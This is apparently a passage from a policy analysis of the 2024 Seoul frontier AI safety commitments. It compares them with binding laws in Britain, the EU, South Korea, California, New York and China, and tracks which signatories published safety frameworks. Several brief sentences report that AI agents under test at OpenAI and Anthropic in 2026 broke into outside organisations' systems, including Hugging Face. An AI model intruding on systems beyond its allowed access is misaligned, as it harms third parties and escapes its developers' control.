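Britain has the best claim to the reach argument, since no signatory has its headquarters there. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (the history of British AI regulation) notes that Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that firms in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the most advanced models. Britain also needs those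 firms, which gives it another reason to ask for pledges rather than impose rules. Smith's opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the US.

Critics can reasonably point to Google DeepMind, which has been in London since 2010, four years before Google bought it. It isn't counted as a British signatory because Google signed as one American company, but Parliament can still pass laws about what a laboratory does in London. If a lack of jurisdiction were the whole reason for relying on pledges, one would expect Britain to have set binding rules for the one leading developer on its own soil.

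The committee's MPs agreed with the defenders of pledges that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction, but they still asked for a law. The Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that they want a new regulator with powers to pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. A British regulator could use at least the deployment and suspension powers on a foreign model offered in Britain.

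### Britain's promise of binding rules

Britain is also the best country for comparing what politicians said with what they did, because the party that won the 2024 election had promised a law. In February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, set out a plan for a statutory code. According to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, the code would require AI companies to share test data with the government, tell it if they planned to develop systems above a certain level of capability, and carry out safety tests.

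The Conservative government that announced the Seoul commitments was less clear about its plans. Replying to Computer Weekly, the technology department's spokesperson cited the signatories' many countries instead of giving a date for mandatory rules. The spokesperson also did not answer whether voluntary commitments were enough given the problems with testing access. Those problems concerned developers that had already promised a British institute early access to their models, and the number of countries on the new list made no difference to that promise.

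Of everything British officials said, this reply looks most like a rationalization, but it is weak evidence. Press officers rarely announce bills on the day of a summit. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024), another law firm's note, also mentions persistent rumours that the Conservatives were working on a law, which many expected to make the voluntary commitments mandatory. If the rumours were true, ministers were treating the pledge as a first draft of legislation, and the spokesperson couldn't say so. The Conservatives lost office in July 2024, before anyone found out whether the rumours were true.

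Labour's manifesto for that election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Nearly all of those companies were foreign, so Labour must have believed a British law could bind at least some of them, which counts against the reach argument.

The new government then softened the commitment. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, it said only that it would "seek to establish the most appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. According to ThePrint, the AI investor Nathan Benaich told reporters that AI labs would be breathing a sigh of relief that the government hadn't rushed ahead. His remark is slight evidence that the labs expected a British law to affect them.

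A year later, the UK still had not passed the law that the historians at the Centre for the Governance of AI were waiting for. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the bill "conspicuously absent" and noted that the government had repeatedly committed to some form of AI legislation.

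By October 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems, and pressure to act had grown. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In the same speech he pointed out that other countries were developing much of the technology Britain depended on. Ministers in 2024 had treated the firms' foreign location as a reason to value a pledge, but Narayan called it a question of "democratic power" and said that the British state needed meaningful control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

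The government did table a clause on 19 October, as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and health. Commentators disagree about how much it would do:

- **A broad power.** Smith reads it as giving ministers power over AI companies anywhere in the world. If an energy company used a foreign model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions.
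- **A narrow one.** Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion article by the head of a firm that monitors AI agents, says the clause lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a loss of oversight or control of an agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* is closer to the narrow reading. It describes the aim as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. On either reading, the clause is hard to reconcile with the claim that Britain relied on pledges because it couldn't legislate for foreign firms. More than two years after Seoul, ministers were asking Parliament for at least some power over foreign developers. Defenders of the reach argument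 can reasonably say that the incidents of 2026 had changed what was politically possible.

In early December 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government's account of his remarks, says that he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. This supports the defenders, because a government sincerely worried about firms beyond its control would seek international agreement. Burnham also spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations. He announced no frontier AI bill, so Google DeepMind in London got the same request as Anthropic in San Francisco.

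According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, the bill was held up for more than two years while the government struggled to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Those are disagreements about what a law should contain, and they would arise even if every AI firm were based in the UK.

### Recruiting firms and checking on them

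A government that valued the pledge for its reach would presumably want more firms to join and want to know whether existing signatories were keeping their word. Two of the four firms added in February 2025 were Chinese, which is some evidence that officials were recruiting for reach. The UK government has not added a firm since, but it may have tried, since companies that decline an invitation seldom announce it.

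There is less sign of governments checking on the signatories. METR, a non-profit, counted the published safety frameworks in December 2025. PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, says it coordinated a cross-party letter about the Seoul commitments that more than 60 British politicians signed. Campaigners and legislators were doing work one might have expected from the government that announced the commitments.

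The best counterexample is AISI. Testing frontier models takes money and staff, and the government has kept providing both. Its 2026 Budget put another £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. But AISI tests models, which is different from checking whether a firm has followed its own framework, and it depends on the firms' consent. The Commons committee notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release, or any action if AISI and the developer disagree about whether the model is safe. Several members of the House of Lords have tried to change this. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes three amendments from Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for AISI.

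None of this shows what ministers were thinking, and other motives would fit the same conduct. A government might collect pledges because summits bring good publicity, or because it fears that regulating first would lose it an AI race. The firms may also have had more say than the governments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and calls the labs' voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design, but also the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems. One explanation Rost considers is that the commitments are voluntary because the labs designed them that way. That fits the Seoul text, which drew on three signatories' own frameworks. If reach had been the main reason for choosing pledges, we would expect governments to have treated the firms they could bind differently from the firms they couldn't. South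 Korea did, at least after the summit. Britain has mostly treated both alike, and so has the United States since it gave up the executive order.

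## Whether one country's law can bind AI firms based elsewhere

A legislature can write rules for firms based abroad, and the European Union, South Korea, California, New York and China all have AI rules that cover at least some foreign developers. Both sides of the argument have mostly accepted that no single legislature could bind all twenty signatories. But if existing rules already bind most of the firms on the Seoul list, the pledge adds much less reach than ministers suggested.

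### Making a rule and enforcing it abroad

Lawyers separate a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. A state can make rules for conduct outside its borders if the conduct has a real connection with the state, such as harming people there. Its power to enforce mostly stops at the border. British officials can't search an office in Beijing or seize a server in California unless the government there agrees.

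In the classic case, a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, killing eight people on the Turkish ship. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch. France objected, but in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice found that Turkey had not broken international law by prosecuting him. The court also held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission. Turkey could therefore apply its criminal law to what a Frenchman had done on a French ship, but it could punish him only because he had come ashore.

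A foreign AI firm that sells in a country has customers, revenue and perhaps an office there, and it depends on local app stores and cloud services. The government can make obeying its rules a condition of selling, so it doesn't need to send anyone abroad to enforce them.

A regulator can do little about a foreign firm that does no business in its market. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from photographs it found on the internet. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and noted that earlier fines from other European regulators had not changed the company's behaviour. Clearview replied that it had no customers or place of business in the EU.

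The threat of losing a market gives a regulator leverage only to the extent that the firm values that market. If the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, a firm that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe would lose far more by leaving than by paying the fine. A firm that earns 1 percent there could lose three years of European revenue to a single fine, so it might sensibly leave before being fined.

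### What the EU AI Act covers

The Council of the EU gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments, voluntary pledges by sixteen AI firms. Under Article 2, the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether the provider is in the Union or in a "third country". The EU was therefore claiming authority over any of the sixteen firms that sold in Europe.

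The European Commission (2025), which enforces these rules through its AI Office, published guidelines on how it interprets them. Under these guidelines, a firm places a model on the market when it offers the model through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use it), builds it into a chatbot or phone app, or uploads it to a public site for download. This applies even if the firm doesn't charge, as long as it is acting in the course of business.

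The Commission also dealt with models that reach Europe indirectly. Suppose a Chinese developer licenses a model to a company in Singapore, which builds it into a tutoring app and sells the app in Spain. The Chinese developer counts as the model's provider even though it has never dealt with a European customer. It can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding use in the EU, but then the Singaporean company takes on the provider's duties.

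A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before releasing a model there. This gives the AI Office a contact within the EU, but the representative is of little use if the firm decides to ignore the Office.

All providers must write a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training, and most must also document their models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, must also assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These additional duties overlap heavily with what the Seoul signatories promised.

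The Commission's powers to enforce all this run roughly in order of severity:

1. It can request documents and information.
2. It can evaluate a model itself.
3. It can ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million figure is the higher one for any firm with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in principle be fined 30 percent of it, while one with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined €3 billion.

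According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the official online text of the clause on corrective measures, a provider in talks with the AI Office may offer to reduce a systemic risk, much as it might in a voluntary pledge, and the Commission can then make that offer legally binding. Britain and South Korea cannot do the same with the promises they collected at Seoul.

### How the Commission has used its powers

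According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a summary of the longer guidelines, the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Firms have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, treated 2 August 2026 as the end of a grace period.

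The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The other went to firms that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the models itself.

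In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative. His law firm acts as representative for some providers, so he saw this first-hand. He writes that in its new requests, the AI Office assumes firms have already worked out whether the law covers their models, drafted their documents and appointed a representative.

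The Commission wrote to more than thirty companies but at first declined to disclose their names or countries, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters that about ten firms with the most advanced models had received the safety questions and about twenty had received the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and firms from China.

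The letters to Chinese firms matter most to the argument about reach. The Commission is treating some Chinese developers as ordinary providers under EU law, while defenders of pledges treat China as beyond the reach of Western law. But the letters alone don't show that the EU can enforce its law against these firms. The test will come if a Chinese firm doesn't answer, or answers badly, and the Commission has to decide whether to fine it or close the EU market to it.

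There is a little more evidence about American firms. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to the outlet's earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act of the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack was an accident in OpenAI's own testing, and the San Francisco company reported it to an office in Brussels because the European law applied to it.

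### Who signed the EU's Code of Practice

Firms can show they comply with these duties by following a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A firm that declines must explain how it complies by other means, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's, and may face more requests for information and access. The Commission may count a signatory's efforts in the firm's favour when setting a fine.

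Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which it keeps up to date, listed 21 signatories in September 2026, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories were on the list.

| Headquarters | Seoul signatories | Of these, signed the EU code |
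|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 7 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI in part) |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 0 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 (Cohere) |
| France | 1 | 1 (Mistral AI) |
| **All** | **20** | **9** |

No known Chinese developer has signed the code, whether or not it was on the Seoul list. Seven firms from China, South Korea and the UAE accepted the voluntary pledge from Britain and South Korea but have not signed the voluntary code from Brussels, which is a point in favour of the pledge. Some of them may have no model on the European market and so no reason to sign the code. The pledge may also have been easier to sign because nobody can punish a firm for ignoring it.

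A firm that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the law. Meta refused, complaining that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong path on AI, but its models in Europe are subject to the same duties. The law therefore reaches more firms than the code's list of signatories suggests. The Seoul list, if anything, overstates the pledge's reach, since a firm can be on it and do very little.

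### The South Korean, American and Chinese laws

The other laws use different triggers, and their penalties vary enormously.

| Law | Which foreign firms it covers | Main duty relevant to safety | Highest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those that place a model on the EU market | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Fines since 2 August 2026 |
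| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Those whose conduct affects the Korean market or users | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Since 22 January 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers whose models people develop, deploy or operate in New York | Much the same as in California | $3 million for a repeat violation | From 1 January 2027 |
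| China's generative AI measures | Those that offer services to the public in mainland China | Pass a security assessment and register, if the service can shape public opinion | Suspension or blocking of the service | Since 15 August 2023 |

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the country co-hosted the summit. A foreign firm with no office in the country must name a local representative, as in the EU, if its revenue or number of Korean users exceeds a set level. The safety duties apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The government also promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. Even after that, a fine of 30 million won would be trivial for a company like Google, so the law depends on foreign firms wanting good relations with Korean officials and customers.

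American state laws matter for the Seoul signatories mainly as domestic law, because at least seven of the eleven US signatories have their headquarters in California. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), California gives a developer 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives 72 hours to report a safety incident. California's law, SB 53, defines the developers it covers by computing power and revenue, wherever they are based, but the state could fine a firm in Shenzhen only through a court with authority over that firm. President Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues point out that overriding such laws generally takes an act of Congress.

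The Chinese measures cover services that any company offers to the public in mainland China. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked, which gives Beijing a better enforcement tool against foreign firms than any Western government has. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models to the public there, so in practice the measures apply almost entirely to Chinese firms. To pass the assessment, a provider has to show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. A recommended national standard from 2025 adds 31 categories of risk, mostly about content, fairness and reliability. Official guidance also mentions weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it isn't binding.

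### Three signatories and five laws

Three firms illustrate how this affects the Seoul signatories. OpenAI represents the large American developers, Mistral AI is the only French signatory, and 01.AI is a Chinese developer, assumed here to sell nothing in Europe.

| Law | OpenAI | Mistral AI | 01.AI, if it sells nothing in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, through its European customers | Yes, as its home law | Only if its models arrive by download or inside another firm's product |
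| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, through its Korean users | If its models affect Korean users | If its models affect Korean users |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, as its home law | Only above the revenue and computing thresholds | Very unlikely, because of its size |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | Only above the thresholds | Very unlikely |
| China's measures | No, because it offers no service there | Only if it offers one there | Yes, as its home law |

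OpenAI will soon be subject to four of these laws. The Seoul commitments add little to those laws on safety, apart from the promise to stop development altogether if no safeguard is good enough. Mistral is subject to a demanding EU law at home and has also signed the code.

Whether EU law binds 01.AI depends on how and where it releases its models. Its Yi models have been available to download from Hugging Face, and the Commission counts an upload to a public repository as placing a model on the market if the model is available in the EU and the upload is part of a business. 01.AI would then be a provider under EU law even with no European customers. But if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold and has a genuinely open licence, the firm doesn't need a representative in the EU or most of the paperwork. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, and has until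 August 2027 to produce them for a model released before August 2025. Neither duty concerns biological weapons or loss of control. If the firm releases no weights and sells only in China, EU law doesn't apply to it, and the Seoul pledge is the only one of these instruments in which it has promised anything about catastrophic risk.

The premise behind the reach argument is partly right, because no single legislature binds all twenty firms in everything they do. But the EU can bind any of them that wants European customers. It can't bind those that stay out of Europe, which are probably few and mostly not the leading developers.

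### Where market access fails

Some firms will choose to stay out of Europe, as developers already do with some of their models, though perhaps for reasons that have little to do with safety rules. Keeping a model out protects Europeans from a faulty product, because they cannot buy it, but does much less to protect them from a model that could help someone in another country make a pathogen. The best point made by defenders of pledges is that an epidemic would reach Europe anyway.

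Freely downloadable models are another weak spot. The AI Act's exemptions for open models don't apply to those with systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid the main safety duties by giving its model away. A licence also doesn't count as open if it allows only research or requires special permission above a certain number of monthly users. But the Commission's power to make a provider recall a model is of little use once thousands of people have copied the weights. Even if a foreign developer's licence forbids use in Europe, people there can still download the model.

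European law covers some firms that modify other companies' models. A company that retrains someone else's model using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original normally becomes the provider of the new version. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently that large. Someone could remove a model's safeguards with far less computing power.

Models that a firm uses only internally are even harder for one country's law to reach. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. It also expects a firm to notify it during training if the model has systemic risk and is intended for the European market. A firm with no plan to release its model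 in Europe has no such duty, however dangerous the model is.

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 happened during tests, before any customer was involved. Both firms offer other models in the EU and, as Boursorama reported, were in close contact with the Commission. Brussels would have had much less power to respond if a firm with no European business had caused the same damage. California's law is better suited to incidents before release, because the frameworks it requires must address catastrophic risks from a developer's own use of its models. Only Beijing has comparable power over a model that a Chinese firm keeps in-house.

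Politics may limit these laws more than their wording does. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US vice-president JD Vance said his government was troubled by reports of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on US technology companies, and that "America cannot and will not accept that" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*). When firms began signing the EU code that summer, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

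Vance's threat has not stopped the Commission from sending questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. But fining an American firm several hundred million euros would be riskier, because Washington could respond with tariffs. Countries with smaller markets than the EU would have even more reason to hesitate. Britain, for example, might pass an extraterritorial law and then not dare to use it. Pledges avoid this problem because foreign governments don't much mind a company making a promise that nobody will enforce.

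Virkkunen said in October that claims about the dangers of AI might partly be marketing, but that a company shouldn't put its own system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

### How the framework duty became law

The central promise at Seoul was that each firm would write and publish a safety framework. Laws in the EU, California and New York have since made something close to this compulsory. In the EU, firms that follow the code's safety chapter must write a "Safety and Security Framework" before they place a model with systemic risk on the market, and firms that don't follow it must show that their alternative is adequate. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text, with higher penalties for repeat offenders.

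The laws fix some weaknesses of the Seoul text by setting requirements in more detail than its signatories promised. The EU code lists four types of risk that every framework must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Firms must define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models will reach it. They must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, two days for irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure and five for a serious security breach.

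Firms send their EU frameworks and model reports to the AI Office through a confidential channel, whereas at Seoul they promised to publish. The regulator therefore learns more than the public. The American laws are closer to the Seoul pledges because they require firms to publish.

The promise to stop has survived only in part. Under the EU code, a firm should go ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable. Neither American law forbids a firm to develop or release a dangerous model. But SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a firm that writes the Seoul promise into its framework could be fined for breaking it, at least until it revises the framework and explains why. This state law has probably added more depth to the promise than any other pledge on the Seoul list has gained. Firms in California still write their own thresholds, so the law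 can be no stricter than the frameworks they publish.

Seoul may deserve only part of the credit for this. Zhang and colleagues trace frameworks back to September 2023, when Anthropic published the first with help from METR, which also put forward a more general proposal. Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, argued that such voluntary commitments could serve as prototypes for regulation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the frameworks companies published informed the rules in the EU, California and New York.

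Legislators might have required safety frameworks even without the Seoul summit. In February 2024, three months before the summit, California's state senate was already considering SB 1047, which would have required large developers to write safety protocols. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, and SB 53 was its milder successor. The EU had settled the text of the AI Act before firms made the Seoul commitments. The Act's drafters could also have borrowed the idea of a framework directly from the firms that already had one.

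The Seoul pledge made it easier to write the duty to publish a framework into law, because most of the large firms legislators wanted to cover had already promised to publish one by the time of the vote. It is hard for a company to argue that a duty is unworkable after promising governments to carry it out. This supports the claim that pledges can help prepare the way for law much better than the claim that they can replace it. The laws also reach firms based abroad, at least those that sell in Europe, which was supposed to be the pledge's special advantage.

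China's rules, by contrast, require no framework of this kind. Zhang and colleagues, four of whom work at Chinese universities, recommend that regulators there require one. They report that none of the three Chinese signatories has published the framework it promised at Seoul. If one of these firms places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it will have to tell the AI Office how it manages that risk or face a possible fine.

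## What the signatories did afterwards and who could hold them to it

Some signatories besides the three Chinese firms also lack a framework. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the published documents, had entries for twelve of the twenty firms. By that count, nine of the eleven American signatories had kept the promise to publish, compared with three of the nine based elsewhere. The argument that pledges can reach firms in many countries depends on the firms outside the United States.

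The table shows when each firm first published a framework and which halting conditions METR found in it. At Seoul, every firm promised that in extreme cases it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risks below its threshold.

| Signatory | Headquarters | First framework | Conditions for halting (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Before Seoul | Deployment and development |
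| Google | United States | Before Seoul | Deployment and development |
| OpenAI | United States | Before Seoul | Deployment and development |
| Meta | United States | By the February 2025 deadline | Deployment and development |
| Microsoft | United States | By the deadline | Deployment and development |
| Amazon | United States | By the deadline | Deployment only |
| Magic | United States | By the deadline | Development only |
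| NVIDIA | United States | By March 2025 | Development only |
| xAI | United States | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | Deployment only |
| IBM | United States | None | |
| Inflection AI | United States | None | |
| Cohere | Canada | By the deadline | Neither |
| Naver | South Korea | By the deadline | Deployment only |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | None | |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | By the deadline | Deployment and development |
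| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | None | |
| Mistral AI | France | None | |
| 01.AI | China | None | |
| MiniMax | China | None | |
| Zhipu.ai | China | None | |

IBM published a summary of governance practices it already had, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones, which is far less capable than frontier AI. A few more firms may have published since METR's December count, which Zhang and colleagues were still using in a June 2026 paper.

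Sources disagree about whether Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, has published its framework. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) marked the framework as published, with implementation in progress. A month later, METR listed Zhipu among the firms that had not published one, and Zhang and colleagues agree with METR. The institute took some of its entries from firms' own answers to a survey, which might explain the difference.

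Mistral, the only European firm on the list, has signed the EU's code, which requires a framework that firms send to the AI Office in confidence. When the Future of Life Institute gave Mistral a failing grade in July 2026, the company told Axios that the grading penalised open-source developers. It argued that its customers download the models and can build in the safety controls they need, and that a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone would also be a risk. That is a reasonable argument about who should control AI, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework, since Meta was also giving away its models' weights when it published one.

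### What the twelve frameworks contain

Counting published frameworks can overstate compliance, because a firm can publish one that leaves out much of what it promised. On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, published grades for the sixteen original signatories. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six firms got an F. The Midas Project judged that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment.

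Meta was one of those ten, although it had published a framework in time. Under that framework, Meta protects its most dangerous models against hacking "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta decides what is commercially practicable, so it is hard to imagine a breach that it would have to admit.

METR's comparison of the twelve documents shows what is missing better than the grades do. Three frameworks (Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's) have no capability thresholds of the kind METR looks for, which are levels of ability that would trigger stronger safeguards. Cohere's focuses on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which matter to its business customers but are not the catastrophic risks ministers discussed at Seoul.

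Only six of the twenty signatories had a framework with thresholds and with conditions for halting both deployment and development: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and G42. G42 was the only one of the six based outside the United States. By July 2026, four of the six had weakened or dropped their commitments to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. The institute did not grade the other two, Microsoft and G42.

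### How much of this the pledge caused

The pledge led at most nine of the seventeen signatories without a safety framework to publish one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies published frameworks following the Seoul summit. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), which summarises an international expert report on AI safety, gives the same number for 2025. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published before the summit, even if they have revised their documents since.

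The dates are good evidence that the pledge produced some of the safety frameworks. Most of the nine came out within days of the Paris summit in February 2025, when no law required them. The EU's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until that August, and California's governor signed SB 53 in September. Firms might have been preparing for rules they could see coming, but that would not explain why so many published in the same week.

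METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December. The promise still applied to the other eight firms, but apparently none of them published a framework in those nine months. The summit seems to have worked as a public deadline, and once it was over, firms that had missed it had little reason to hurry.

The twelve firms kept improving their documents a little. Between the two counts, METR found one more framework with conditions for halting deployment and one more with conditions for halting development. By then, though, the law could also explain such changes. xAI replaced its draft with a final version in August 2025, the month the EU's duties began, and METR's December edition put passages from the EU code and SB 53 beside the firms' own policies. From mid-2025 on, it is hard to tell whether a firm with customers in Europe or offices in California was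 keeping its Seoul pledge or preparing for a regulator.

The nine new frameworks also differ in how plausible it is that the pledge caused them:

- **Amazon, Meta and Microsoft** belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading developers, along with the three firms that already had frameworks. They would probably have written one anyway, perhaps later.
- **Magic, NVIDIA and xAI** are harder to judge. They are American firms outside the Forum, and Magic and NVIDIA joined the official list only three days before the deadline.
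- **Cohere, Naver and G42** are the best cases for the pledge. None of them was in the small circle where frameworks were spreading, and no law in Canada, South Korea or the UAE required one at the time.

If that is right, the clearest gain from the pledge's wide reach is three documents from three countries, one of which has thresholds.

### Signatories beside similar firms that did not sign

Another way to look for an effect is to compare a signatory with a similar firm that never signed. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using the American grade-point scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). The index includes two Chinese firms that never signed, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and one that did.

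| Company | Signed at Seoul | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral AI | Yes | F | 0.33 |

Zhipu's and Alibaba's scores differ by a hundredth of a point, and their frameworks received the same grade. Mistral, a signatory, came last of the nine firms, behind DeepSeek.

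Four companies are too few to support a firm conclusion. Alibaba is much bigger than Zhipu and has more people to write policies. The reviewers worked mostly from public documents, and several of them are known for their worries about advanced AI, so they may mark down firms that publish little. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul pledge, but they were among seventeen Chinese companies that signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024, promising to test their models before release. Those commitments may have had the same effect on them as the Seoul pledge had on Zhipu.

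According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, the people behind the Seoul text approached several Chinese companies before the summit and only Zhipu agreed to sign. A firm willing to say yes to a foreign government was probably already more open to outsiders. Zhipu was also one of the five firms that answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply. This self-selection should make signatories look better than the pledge alone would, but Zhipu scored no better than Alibaba.

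### The White House commitments as a comparison

There is little evidence of what the Seoul signatories did afterwards, but researchers have studied an earlier pledge, the White House's 2023 commitments, more closely. Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies that had signed it, dividing its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text. One is whether a firm runs a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and another is whether it reports its models' limitations.

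Two of the researchers then separately scored every firm on every indicator, making 480 pairs of judgements. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers used only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A firm got a point if the documents showed that it had met the indicator, and nothing if the researchers found no evidence.

| Group | Average score |
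|---|---|
| All sixteen companies | 53% |
| The seven that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| The eight that signed in September 2023 | 45% |
| The six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74% |
| The ten companies outside the Forum | 41% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points, and Apple lowest, with 4. Apple did not sign until July 2024, so it had less time than the others to act on the pledges.

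The 53 percent score is not the share of promises that firms kept. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the firms had not promised to publish evidence, so a company could do everything it had pledged and still score badly. The scoring was generous in other places. Fourteen firms got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, though several of them make no models that produce either.

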